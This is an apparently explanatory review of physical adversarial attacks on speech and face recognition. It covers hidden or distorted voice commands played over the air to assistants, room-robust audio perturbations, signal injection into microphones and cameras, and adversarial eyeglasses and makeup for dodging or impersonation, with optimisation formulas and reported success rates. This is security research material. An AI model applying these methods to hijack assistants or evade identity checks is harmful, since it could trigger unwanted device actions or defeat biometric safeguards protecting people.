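# Physical attacks on speech and face recognition: hidden audio commands and adversarial makeup

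## How speech and face recognition work and how a sensor can mislead them

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text or actions, and face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored records of known people. Phones, smart speakers, payment apps and border gates depend on one or the other. Both kinds of software work only with data from a sensor, so anyone who can change what reaches the microphone or camera can sometimes change the result without tampering with the computer. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have hidden voice commands in songs and noise, and have designed glasses, stickers and makeup that keep a face from matching its owner's record or make it match someone else's. Such an attack has to keep working through every stage between the sensor and the final decision, including stages the user doesn't see.

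### From a spoken command to an action

On a phone or smart speaker, a small program called the wake-word detector continuously checks incoming sound for a phrase such as "Siri", and the more powerful model that handles requests switches on only after a detection, as Krzywicki and Wodnicki explain in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026).

Apple has described the series of checks that iOS 17 used to decide whether someone was addressing the phone. A low-power detector cuts the microphone signal into short frames and estimates how well each frame fits 23 possible states. Three states represent each of the seven basic speech sounds in the trigger phrase, and the other two represent silence and background. The detector combines its estimates over many frames into one score. An earlier Apple article says that Siri wakes up if this score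 is high enough. This first detector is permissive by design. A larger model then rechecks the same audio, another compares the voice with the owner's, and a last check examines the whole utterance for signs that nobody was addressing the phone.

Speech can pass a wake-word check by accident. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a case in which someone on television says a phrase that resembles the wake word. The recogniser produces a clean transcript, nothing in the transcript shows that the activation was unintended, and the assistant responds. Assistants can also accept speech without a wake word for a while after legitimate use. According to *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), production assistants typically require the wake word for the first request but not for follow-up requests.

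Behind the gate sits the speech recogniser proper. A microphone signal at the common rate of 16 kilohertz contains 16,000 measurements a second, and the recogniser does not work on these directly. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *FireRedASR2S*, describe a current system that cuts the signal into windows 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes for each window the energy in 80 frequency bands. One second of sound thus becomes 100 rows of 80 numbers, the acoustic features. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by giving low frequencies more room than high ones:

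m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), for a frequency of f hertz.

On this scale the step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 units, and the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz only about 20. This imitation of the ear is coarse, so two sounds can yield nearly the same features while a person hears speech in one and noise in the other. An attacker can exploit this discrepancy, and *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), treats such attacks as a separate class.

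A neural network uses the features to estimate which characters or word fragments the speaker is saying. In the older design that Abdullah and colleagues describe, it does this frame by frame, and the raw output for "lock" may look like "llo-ockk". A decoder then compares several candidate strings and picks a probable word. In Xu and colleagues' system, a large language model writes the transcript instead. Their system also has a filter in front of the recogniser that passes speech and singing but drops instrumental music, silence and noise, so a command hidden in an instrumental track would have to get past both.

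The last step turns words into actions. In *DESAMO* (2025), a prototype for smart homes, a user can say "turn on the air conditioner" or just "It's getting hot", and a language model responds with a line of code, ACOn(), which the system executes. The model takes audio directly as input, without a transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out that transcription discards everything except the words, while audio-language models like this one also keep features such as the speaker's identity. Skipping the transcript also means that a safety filter may have no text to inspect between the sound and the action.

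### From a face to a score

Face recognition reduces a camera frame to a much smaller set of numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives typical figures. A frame holds about 2 million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks, and an alignment step rotates and scales the face until the landmarks fall on standard positions, which leaves a picture of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112). A neural network converts that picture into 512 numbers, called the face embedding, and the system compares only these embeddings.

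Face recognition depends heavily on its early steps. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes two thirds of the errors. A disguise can therefore interfere with recognition before the system computes the embedding, by hiding the face from the detector or shifting the landmarks.

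Engineers train the embedding network on many photos of many people, so that photos of one person land close together and photos of different people land far apart. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity,

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. If S reaches the match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person.

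Verification compares a face with one record, as when a phone checks whether its owner is holding it. Identification compares a face with many records, as when a camera system searches a watchlist. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes identification as ranking the whole database by similarity to the new face. Because identification makes more comparisons, it is more likely to produce a false match at the same error rate. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a stranger who picks up a phone has a 0.1% chance of a match. If the stranger's face is compared with 1,000 records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, provided the comparisons are independent.

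Operators choose the threshold with this rate in mind. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) compared images of 50 people, which gave 1,225 pairs of strangers, and set thresholds that let through 0.1%, 1% or 5% of those pairs. At 0.1% that is about one pair, so the strictest threshold depends on the one or two most similar strangers in the set. Thresholds can also differ widely between systems that use the same family of embedding network, ArcFace, and the same cosine measure. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, declares a match above a similarity of 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, does so above 0.72. An attack that shifts a score by a fixed amount could therefore succeed against only one of them.

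To see what an attacker has to achieve, suppose that a person scores 0.70 against their own record and 0.10 against a stranger's, and that the system accepts any score of 0.40 or more.

| Goal | Score before | Score needed | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging: fail to match one's own record | 0.70 | below 0.40 | remove more than 0.30 |
| Impersonation: match the stranger's record | 0.10 | 0.40 or more | add at least 0.30 |

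If the operator raises the threshold to 0.50, impersonation gets harder, since it must now add 0.40 to the score, but dodging gets easier, since it need only remove a little over 0.20, so no setting protects against both. Impersonation is usually harder even when both attacks need the same change in score, because an impersonator has to move towards one particular record, while a dodger can move away from their own record in any direction.

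### Adversarial examples

Some faces and voices fool recognisers by chance. What made the subject a research field was the discovery that an attacker can compute an input that does so. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for images that they had altered almost imperceptibly and that a neural network then misclassified. They stated the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, f the model, l the wrong output that the attacker wants, and r the perturbation, meaning the change added to the image:

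minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1.

In words, find the smallest change that makes the model give the chosen answer. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum instead,

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss measures how far the model's output is from l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts against it. The calculation relies on the same tool that engineers use to train networks, the gradient, which gives for every input value the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The attacker changes all the values slightly, recalculates, and repeats until the output flips. For sound, x is a recording and l a transcript. For a face, the attacker can replace the loss with the similarity score and push it up towards someone else's record or down from the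 person's own.

The changes can be tiny. Szegedy and colleagues measured an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network labelled every altered picture in their printed examples an ostrich. A second test shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The team added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong made the targeted networks misclassify every digit.

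In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient directly. The makers of commercial assistants and face recognisers keep their parameters secret, so attacks on those products are usually black-box. There are two main ways to attack without the parameters. One is to send the target many inputs and infer from its outputs which changes help. This takes time, may cost money and can attract notice. The other, which researchers call transfer, is to build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker controls, and hope that it also works on the target.

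Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, but the success rate varied widely. They made adversarial images of digits for each of six models and fed them to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair. For speech, Abdullah and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial sounds built with gradients almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser trained with the same architecture, data and starting values. That result applies to the systems and methods of its time, and it doesn't cover attacks that exploit the feature step, which depend less on the particular model that follows.

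Attacks can also be targeted, aiming for one chosen wrong output, or untargeted, aiming for any wrong output. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". The attack is targeted if the transcript must be "open" and untargeted if any other wrong transcript will do. Some targets are harder to reach than others, since it is easier to change "lock" to "clock" than to "open". In face recognition, impersonation is targeted and dodging is untargeted. A hidden voice command is nearly always targeted, because a garbled transcript would not trigger the action the attacker wants. The same success rate may therefore mean very different things in two experiments.

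### What counts as a physical-world attack

In all the 2013 results, the researchers fed altered files directly to the model, which a real attacker often cannot do. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still work when the model receives only what a camera records. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and gave the photos to an image classifier. It still misclassified a large fraction of them, although the team had not adjusted the images for the printer or the camera. The paper also suggested that a song could contain voice commands that only a machine recognises, and that subtle markings on a face could make software identify the person as someone else while people still recognise them.

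On this basis, a physical-world attack is one that reaches the model through its ordinary sensor. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) separates physical attacks, which act before the camera takes the picture, from digital attacks, which alter the pixels afterwards. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a face, adds a middle category for methods that work during capture inside the camera, where the sensor has weaknesses of its own.

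Three kinds of attack fit the definition, and they exploit different faults. With a physical adversarial example the sensor works properly and the model makes the mistake. The perturbation is now a real thing, such as a sound from a loudspeaker or a pattern on a pair of glasses, and this changes the mathematics. An attacker cannot adjust every pixel of a scene, so Wang and colleagues write the altered face as

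x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where the mask M is 1 on the area of the glasses or sticker and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern. Inside the mask the change may be as strong as the attacker likes. People will see the glasses, of course. What they should not see is anything suspicious about them, which is a much looser standard of "hidden" than the one that Szegedy and colleagues met.

Signal injection makes a sensor register a signal through a physical effect it was not designed to respond to. For example, microphones pick up some ultrasound, and Abdullah and colleagues describe attacks in which a command sent above the range of human hearing becomes a signal in the audible range inside the microphone. The flaw is in the hardware, since the recogniser transcribes the command correctly.

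Cameras have similar weaknesses. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used radio interference to add faint stripes to the picture from an unmodified phone, then measured how often a face failed to match itself. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, the failure rate rose from 0.66% to 100% for a recogniser built on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, and from 0% to 22% for the commercial product VeriLook. Two recent models made specifically for faces stayed at 0%, so whether a sensor fault causes a recognition error also depends on the model. The faces were recordings on a laptop screen, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work with live people.

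In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor an object or an appearance meant to interfere with its decision. The simplest case is a photo of an authorised user. The camera records the photo accurately, and the recogniser correctly matches the face to the user. The system's only error is to assume that the user is present, which a separate liveness check has to catch. A presentation attack can also be a physical adversarial example. Glasses with an adversarial pattern are a physical adversarial example because of how their maker computed the pattern, and a presentation attack because the wearer shows them to a biometric sensor.

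An adversarial song uploaded to a transcription service as a file is an adversarial example and may contain a working hidden command, but it is not a physical-world attack because no microphone is involved. The same song played through a loudspeaker near a smart speaker is a physical-world attack if it still works. This is difficult because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound. A list that Abdullah and colleagues compiled in 2020 includes twelve attacks whose audio sounds clean to a listener, and only three of them had worked over the air, meaning from a loudspeaker to a microphone.

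A printed photo held up to a camera is a physical presentation attack. It is not an adversarial example, because the attacker has not optimised anything, but it would be both if the attacker printed a computed pattern on it.

The hardest case to classify is a fake video fed in through a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as a real camera. A bank's app may receive the same pixels as it would from a screen held in front of the lens. But the video enters after the point of capture, so no physical sensor records it, and the attack is digital under Wang and colleagues' distinction. Security companies often call it an injection attack, which is easily confused with signal injection, an attack on the sensor itself. Evidence that a virtual camera can defeat a bank's identity check doesn't show whether makeup or a mask would, and a defence that looks for the edge of a screen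 or the texture of paper will find neither in a video fed in this way.

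## How a signal changes between the attacker and the model

A perturbation that works as a file often fails when someone plays or wears it, because rooms, light and equipment alter the signal on its way to the model. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) altered speech recordings so that an open-source recogniser would transcribe them as one of four chosen sentences, such as "Please open the door". They found a working perturbation in 94.5% of attempts when they fed the files directly to the recogniser. After they added simulated echoes, noise and delays to the same files, the recogniser never returned the chosen sentence.

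### What a room does to a sound

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker first, and then many weaker copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. The room impulse response, h, describes this pattern of echoes. Its first value gives the strength of the direct sound, and each later value gives the strength of whatever arrives one sample later. If x is the carrier, d the perturbation and n the background noise, the microphone receives

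y = h * (x + d) + n.

The star stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies. For any signal s, the result at sample k is

(h * s)(k) = h(0) · s(k) + h(1) · s(k − 1) + h(2) · s(k − 2) + …

The equipment alters the sound too. A small loudspeaker reproduces deep notes weakly, for example, and a microphone picks up some frequencies better than others. With u for the loudspeaker's response and m for the microphone's, the path becomes

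y = m * (h * u * (x + d) + n).

Engineers commonly treat a room as a linear system that stays the same over time, according to *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020). This is an approximation, because the room's impulse response, h, changes when someone walks across the room, and a loudspeaker at full volume can distort the sound in ways that convolution can't describe.

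Because the system is linear, h * (x + d) equals h * x + h * d, so one can calculate the room's effect on the perturbation separately. If a room has a single echo that arrives one sample after the direct sound at 60% of its strength, then h = (1, 0.6). In this room, a perturbation that flips sign at every sample, (1, −1, 1, −1), reaches the microphone as (1, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.6). Every echo except the last lands on a value of the opposite sign and cancels 60% of it. A slower perturbation, (1, 1, −1, −1), arrives as (1, 1.6, −0.4, −1.6, −0.6), and much of it survives.

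The result reverses if the echo arrives two samples late, so slow patterns are not always safer. The table gives the energy of each pattern, which is the sum of its squared values. Both patterns have an energy of 4 when they leave the loudspeaker.

| Perturbation | Energy with the echo one sample late | Energy with the echo two samples late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.84 | 7.84 |
| Slow: 1, 1, −1, −1 | 6.64 | 3.04 |

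At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about 2 centimetres between samples. Moving a phone by a few centimetres can therefore change which parts of a perturbation reach the microphone. An attacker who knew h exactly could compensate for it in advance, but measuring h requires recording at the target microphone's position.

Ordinary speech withstands the same changes much better. In a test described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), phones re-recorded clean speech from a loudspeaker, and the recogniser's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in a reference text) was only 7.45%. A spoken word has many redundant cues, so losing some does little harm, but a computed perturbation may depend on a precise combination of small values.

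How much background noise weakens an attack depends on the kind of noise. *AS2T* (2022) reports simulated attacks on speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, and counts any wrong identity as a success. With white noise, a steady hiss across all frequencies, the attack succeeded 69.7% of the time when the signal had 100 times the power of the noise, and 7.5% of the time when it had 10 times the power. With a babble of voices at the same 10-to-1 ratio, it succeeded 90.9% of the time. The babble itself may account for some of those successes, since other voices can make the system misidentify the speaker.

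An attacker also can't know where the recogniser's first window will start relative to the played sound. A perturbation tuned to one alignment may fail at another, so Ettenhofer and colleagues, like several teams before them, shifted the audio by random amounts during the optimisation.

### Expectation over transformation

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They also measured how often the images failed, using a destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after printing and photographing. The rate was 12.5% for a crude method that changes every pixel by the same amount in one step. It was 72.2% for a method that refines the perturbation over many small steps towards one chosen wrong label, with the same limit on the change to any pixel.

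The finer perturbations failed more often for much the same reason as the fast pattern in the echo example. A camera that averages two neighbouring points erases the fine pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), leaving (0, 0, 0), but only weakens the coarser pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), leaving (1, 0, −1). Fooling the classifier confidently as a digital file did not predict success on paper either. When Kurakin and colleagues selected only images that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, 87.5% of those made with the refined method no longer fooled it after being printed and photographed.

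Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the physical changes into the optimisation and named the method expectation over transformation. Let T be a range of conditions the attacker expects, and t one condition drawn at random from it, such as a certain angle and brightness. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that

maximises the average over t of [ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ].

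Here P(l | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong output l after the change t. The second term penalises visible differences from the original x, weighted by the constant λ. The program can't calculate the average exactly, so it estimates it by drawing a batch of random conditions, applying each one to the current x′, and running the model on the results. It then changes x′ slightly in the direction that helps most on average, and repeats with fresh conditions. Over many rounds, changes that help under only one condition tend to cancel out.

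Athalye and colleagues tested the method on two 3D-printed objects, a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photos of each from many angles. The classifier gave the chosen label to 82% of the turtle photos and 59% of the baseball photos. It labelled only 2% of the turtle photos and 10% of the baseball photos correctly, and gave the rest other wrong labels.

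Making a perturbation robust to a wider range of conditions generally requires making it larger, and if the range is too wide, no perturbation works. The attacker also has to guess the range, and the perturbation is not guaranteed to work outside it. An example optimised for the physical path can also fail as a file. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an experiment with six printed images in which perturbations computed only for the file stopped working once printed. Those computed with the printer and camera in the loop often reduced the classifier's accuracy on the photos to zero, but worked poorly on the original files.

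For sound, the random condition is the room, so t(x′) becomes h * x′ + n with a different h each time. Attacks that hide commands in music use the same approach, and so do tests of defences. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), which proposes a defence for assistants that listen while they talk, simulates attacks across 120 rooms with background babble.

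### Glasses and makeup

A pattern on a face has to keep working despite changes in pose, distance and light, as well as the camera's processing. Wei and colleagues point out that the wearer cannot readjust the pattern once it is in use. Turning the head shifts and narrows the pattern in the picture. When the wearer steps back, the pattern covers fewer pixels, and enlarging the face to the recogniser's standard size does not restore the lost detail.

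In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, dealt with several of these problems for printed eyeglass frames. They looked for one pattern r that works on a whole set X of photos of the wearer. For impersonation, they minimised

Σ loss(x + r, l) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r),

where the sum runs over every photo x in X and l is the person to impersonate. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight two physical requirements. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

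TV(r) = Σ √[ (r(i, j) − r(i + 1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j + 1))² ].

A pattern with low total variation is smooth and has larger patches, which a camera can record more faithfully than single-pixel speckles. The non-printability score (NPS) rises when the pattern contains colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The eyeglass frames carrying the pattern covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020).

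The set of photos serves the same purpose as the random transformations in Athalye and colleagues' method, but it covers only the variation in those photos. Athalye and colleagues noted that the glasses attack used portraits taken from the front. They also treated colour differently, adding random colour errors to the simulated conditions, because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next and a fixed list of printable colours would not have helped.

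Makeup, like the unreliable 3D printer, reproduces a computed pattern less accurately than the printed frames do. Its colour depends on the skin beneath and how thickly someone applies it, and a person working by hand can't place edges exactly where the computer did or repeat the result exactly the next day. In principle, an attacker can simulate these errors too, by randomly shifting the position, strength and colour of each patch. But tolerating more error generally requires a larger perturbation, and so heavier or more extensive makeup. Trials on real faces are needed to determine whether such makeup can still look ordinary.

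Computer simulations cannot answer that question. Researchers often add glasses or makeup to photos digitally because it is much faster than making them and photographing people wearing them. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, notes that such simulated attacks have fewer constraints than real ones. Their success rates are therefore better read as an upper limit on how often the same attacks would succeed if people wore the actual glasses or makeup.

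### Targeted commands in real rooms

Several teams have played their audio attacks in real rooms. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. The attack was white-box and targeted, and an example counted as successful only if Kaldi returned the attacker's sentence with no wrong words. The team simulated box-shaped rooms, randomly varying the room size, the loudspeaker and microphone positions, and the reverberation time, which is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. They added the echo calculation as a layer in front of Kaldi's neural network so that the gradient ran back to the recording.

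They then played the results in three rooms that they had not used in the optimisation, first with a clear line between loudspeaker and microphone and then without one. To block the line, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the office with the door open. The word error rates in the table compare the transcript with the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

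| Room | Clear line: word error rate | Clear line: exact | Blocked: word error rate | Blocked: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

The attack produced 4 exact successes out of 60 with a clear line of sight and 1 out of 60 without one. Schönherr and colleagues argue that one success is enough, since an attacker can compute many candidates and play the most robust. This argument has some merit, but an attacker without access to the target's room would still have to find out which candidate works there.

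The attack worked best in the lecture room, which had the longest reverberation, so reverberation time alone does not predict success. But longer reverberation did hurt the attack in a laboratory where the team changed only the reverberation. With the shortest simulated echoes, the error rate rose from 42.2% at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds to 91.6% at 0.65 seconds. Simulating echoes sixteen times as long cut the error rate at 0.65 seconds to 68.7%, but made the perturbation louder and took four times as much computing.

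Schönherr and colleagues concluded that generic attacks did better than attacks optimised for rooms like their laboratory, but their results are mixed on whether knowing the room helps. The generic attacks had better word error rates with all three carriers (speech, music and birdsong), but each kind of attack had 6 exact successes out of 60. The generic attacks had five with speech, one with music and none with birdsong, while the adapted ones had two with each.

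Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite in a small office. Their attack, optimised over a wide range of simulated rooms to be transcribed as "Please open the door", produced that exact sentence 86% of the time in simulation but never over the air, even with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone. When they narrowed the range of reverberation times to fit the office, the success rate over the air rose to 8.4%. Two of the 50 recordings worked on every playback, and most of the others never did. The two teams used different recognisers, rooms and equipment, and both results are uncertain because there were so few successes.

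Simulating more rooms helped in Ettenhofer and colleagues' simulated tests. With a fixed pool of 32 room responses, 14% to 18% of transcripts were exact. With 128, the share rose to 46% to 48%, and generating new responses at every step raised it to 86%. But none of these attacks produced an exact transcript in the real office. The team suspected that the simulation was missing something, possibly the effect of the loudspeaker and the microphone.

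Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, added that effect. The attack, again targeted and white-box, was against Wav2Vec2, an open-source recogniser. Every step used the full set of more than 700 simulated rooms. A filter simulated the limited frequency range of ordinary loudspeakers and microphones, and random silences before and after the audio kept the perturbation from depending on one alignment. Protopopov also penalised any part of the perturbation that people would probably hear, and raised the penalty each time the attack worked in every simulated room.

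The first version that worked in every simulated room was computed in an hour, before any penalty applied. In ten plays from a portable speaker to a laptop, it never produced the exact sentence, and its word error rate was 44%. A quieter version, with the penalty at 15% of its intended final strength, took 11.5 hours to compute. It succeeded in 4 of 10 plays and had a word error rate of 9%. Protopopov repeated the test with parts of the simulation left out.

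| Simulation used for the quieter attack | Exact transcripts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 of 10 | 11.5 hours |
| Without loudspeaker and microphone | 2 of 10 | 8.2 hours |
| Without time shifts | 1 of 10 | 5.0 hours |
| Without rooms | 0 of 10 | 1.1 hours |

The rooms seem to matter most, since without them the recogniser got 87% of the words wrong. The other differences amount to a few playbacks of a single recording and could be chance. Protopopov was surprised that a quieter perturbation worked better. This may be because the quieter version also went through many more rounds of optimisation, so the test does not separate the effect of quietness from that of extra computing.

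Making the perturbation even quieter would have taken too long, because the number of rounds grew exponentially with the penalty and 10,000 rounds took just over two days. Protopopov stopped well short of the goal, and people could still hear the perturbation as noise in the recording.

### Garbled transcripts and executed commands

Studies that count something easier to achieve report much larger success figures. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) built a fast simulation of acoustic attacks and used it to run more than 8 million evaluations on wav2vec and Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would take an error rate of 20% to about 39%. This was the largest increase reported, so most may have been much smaller.

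Here a higher error rate means a more successful attack, the reverse of the convention in *IMPERIO*. The figure shows that sound can disrupt transcription, which matters to someone dictating a message or relying on live captions, but not that an attacker can make an assistant carry out a chosen command. The same is true of the playback test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, where adversarial audio had a word error rate of 78.23%, about ten times the rate for clean speech. That test took place in one indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which includes playback tests in an office and an apartment, reports the two outcomes separately, with a success rate for targeted attacks and a word error rate for untargeted ones.

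Cullen and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure loudness. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the carrier / power of the perturbation),

and a higher value means a quieter perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), for example, holds it at 20 decibels in all its transfer tests, so that the carrier has 100 times the power of the perturbation. A single number is adequate for a file. In a room, however, the ratio at the loudspeaker can differ from the ratio at the microphone, because the echoes may weaken the perturbation more than the carrier or the other way round. Cullen and colleagues therefore split the measure in two, one part for how well the attack is concealed at its source and the other for how effective it is at the victim's device.

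A single signal-to-noise ratio can mislead, as the echo example shows. The fast and slow patterns leave the loudspeaker with equal energy, so with the same carrier they have the same ratio there. When the echo arrives one sample late, the slow pattern reaches the microphone with 3.6 times the energy of the fast one, a difference of 5.6 decibels. A person elsewhere in the room would hear another mixture.

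## What it means for a command to be hidden from listeners

A sound that reaches a device's microphone usually reaches the people nearby too, but a command in that sound can stay hidden from them in four ways. They may hear a noise without recognizing it as words. A louder sound may mask the attacker's changes, so that people hear only an ordinary song or sentence. The signal may be outside the range of human hearing. Or people may fail to notice an audible command because their attention is elsewhere, which matters most for commands in music.

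Papers use words like "hidden", "inaudible" and "imperceptible" for several different properties, each of which needs its own evidence. Listeners may notice a burst of noise even if none of them can transcribe it. The defences differ too, since software that ignores masked sound will not stop a command that people hear as noise.

### Heard but not understood

A recogniser's acoustic features leave out much of the fine detail that helps people follow speech. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this difference. Its title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google".

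The team calculated the features of a recorded command, keeping less detail than usual, and converted them back into sound, with noise filling in the missing detail. A recogniser can still identify the words because the features it needs are nearly intact, but a person hears something badly distorted. The attack was black-box, so the team used trial and error to find versions that the recogniser accepted and people struggled to understand.

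Vaidya and colleagues played the results to Google Now on a Samsung phone from loudspeakers 30 centimetres away in a quiet room. Two of the researchers had listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105, which the team narrowed down with the help of online listeners, preferring the commands that people found hardest to understand. All the selected commands worked on the phone. Over 95% of listeners transcribed the clean "OK Google" perfectly. For the distorted version, the median transcript needed as many corrections as the phrase has speech sounds. Because of the selection, these figures describe the best commands the team could find, not the method's typical output.

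In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the attack under harder conditions. They put loudspeakers about three metres from two phones in a conference room and added recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The command had about 32 times the power of the noise. The table shows how often the phones interpreted the command correctly and what share of listeners' transcripts had the right meaning.

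| Command | Phones: normal | Phones: distorted | Listeners: normal | Listeners: distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" became much harder for people to understand without becoming harder for the phones to recognise. About 22% of listeners still understood it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five people in a room would understand it is 71%, if each person's chance is independent. The phones also stopped recognising speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

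Carlini and colleagues hid commands far better in a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. They computed the sound directly from the recogniser's model and gave each speech sound as few frames as possible, often four, where normal speech might use a dozen. The length of a speech sound has little effect on the recogniser but matters to human listeners. Only one of 377 transcripts by listeners had the right meaning. When one such command was played 100 times, Sphinx recognised it 82 times.

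However, the conditions were very favourable to the attacker. The loudspeaker stood half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no noise. The program took 32 hours to compute the command, repeatedly playing the sound through that loudspeaker, recording it and correcting it.

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) presents a much faster method that needs no knowledge of the model. It distorts recordings in four ways: reversing very short slices of the sound, scrambling the phase of its frequencies, adding high tones that recognisers filter out, and speeding it up. Reversal worked best, and a slice of only two samples, (3, 1), illustrates why. Its frequency values are the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. The reversed slice, (1, 3), has a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. Recognisers usually keep the size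 of each value and drop the sign, so they process both slices identically. People hear the breaks between the reversed slices as noise.

The team tested 12 systems, 10 that transcribe speech and two that identify the speaker, and found a working file for every phrase they tried. They also played recordings to a microphone about 30 centimetres away and gave what it picked up to seven of the transcription systems. These transcribed 35 of 39 recordings correctly, after the team switched to less distorted versions for one system that had rejected all the first ones. The phrases included "open the door" but no wake words, and no assistant acted on them, so the test covers only part of an attack on a smart speaker.

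Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test and relied instead on published research about hearing. They argue that online tests like Carlini and colleagues' leave too much uncontrolled, including the listeners' age, hearing, first language and headphones. Those differences make any single percentage uncertain, but they affect normal and distorted recordings alike, so comparing how well listeners understand the two is still informative. Without that comparison, Abdullah and colleagues' test, the widest on machines, doesn't measure how many people would have understood the commands.

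### How expectation changes what people hear

A distorted command is easier to understand when the listener already knows what it is supposed to say. On the web page with their recordings, Abdullah and colleagues warn that the audio becomes understandable as soon as the listener knows the text, so they withhold the text. A demonstration video with captions can therefore make a well-hidden command seem obvious. Attackers always know the text, so they have the same difficulty judging their own commands. Carlini and colleagues recommend several rounds of tests with outsiders.

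Listeners may also understand a distorted command because they know the phrase from everyday life. Carlini and colleagues had thought their distorted "Call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners understood it slightly more often than the normal recording. The listeners were all US citizens, and the researchers suggest they may have guessed the phrase because it was familiar. Vaidya and colleagues similarly found that more listeners could make out a command to open Facebook than one to open xkcd, a much less visited website.

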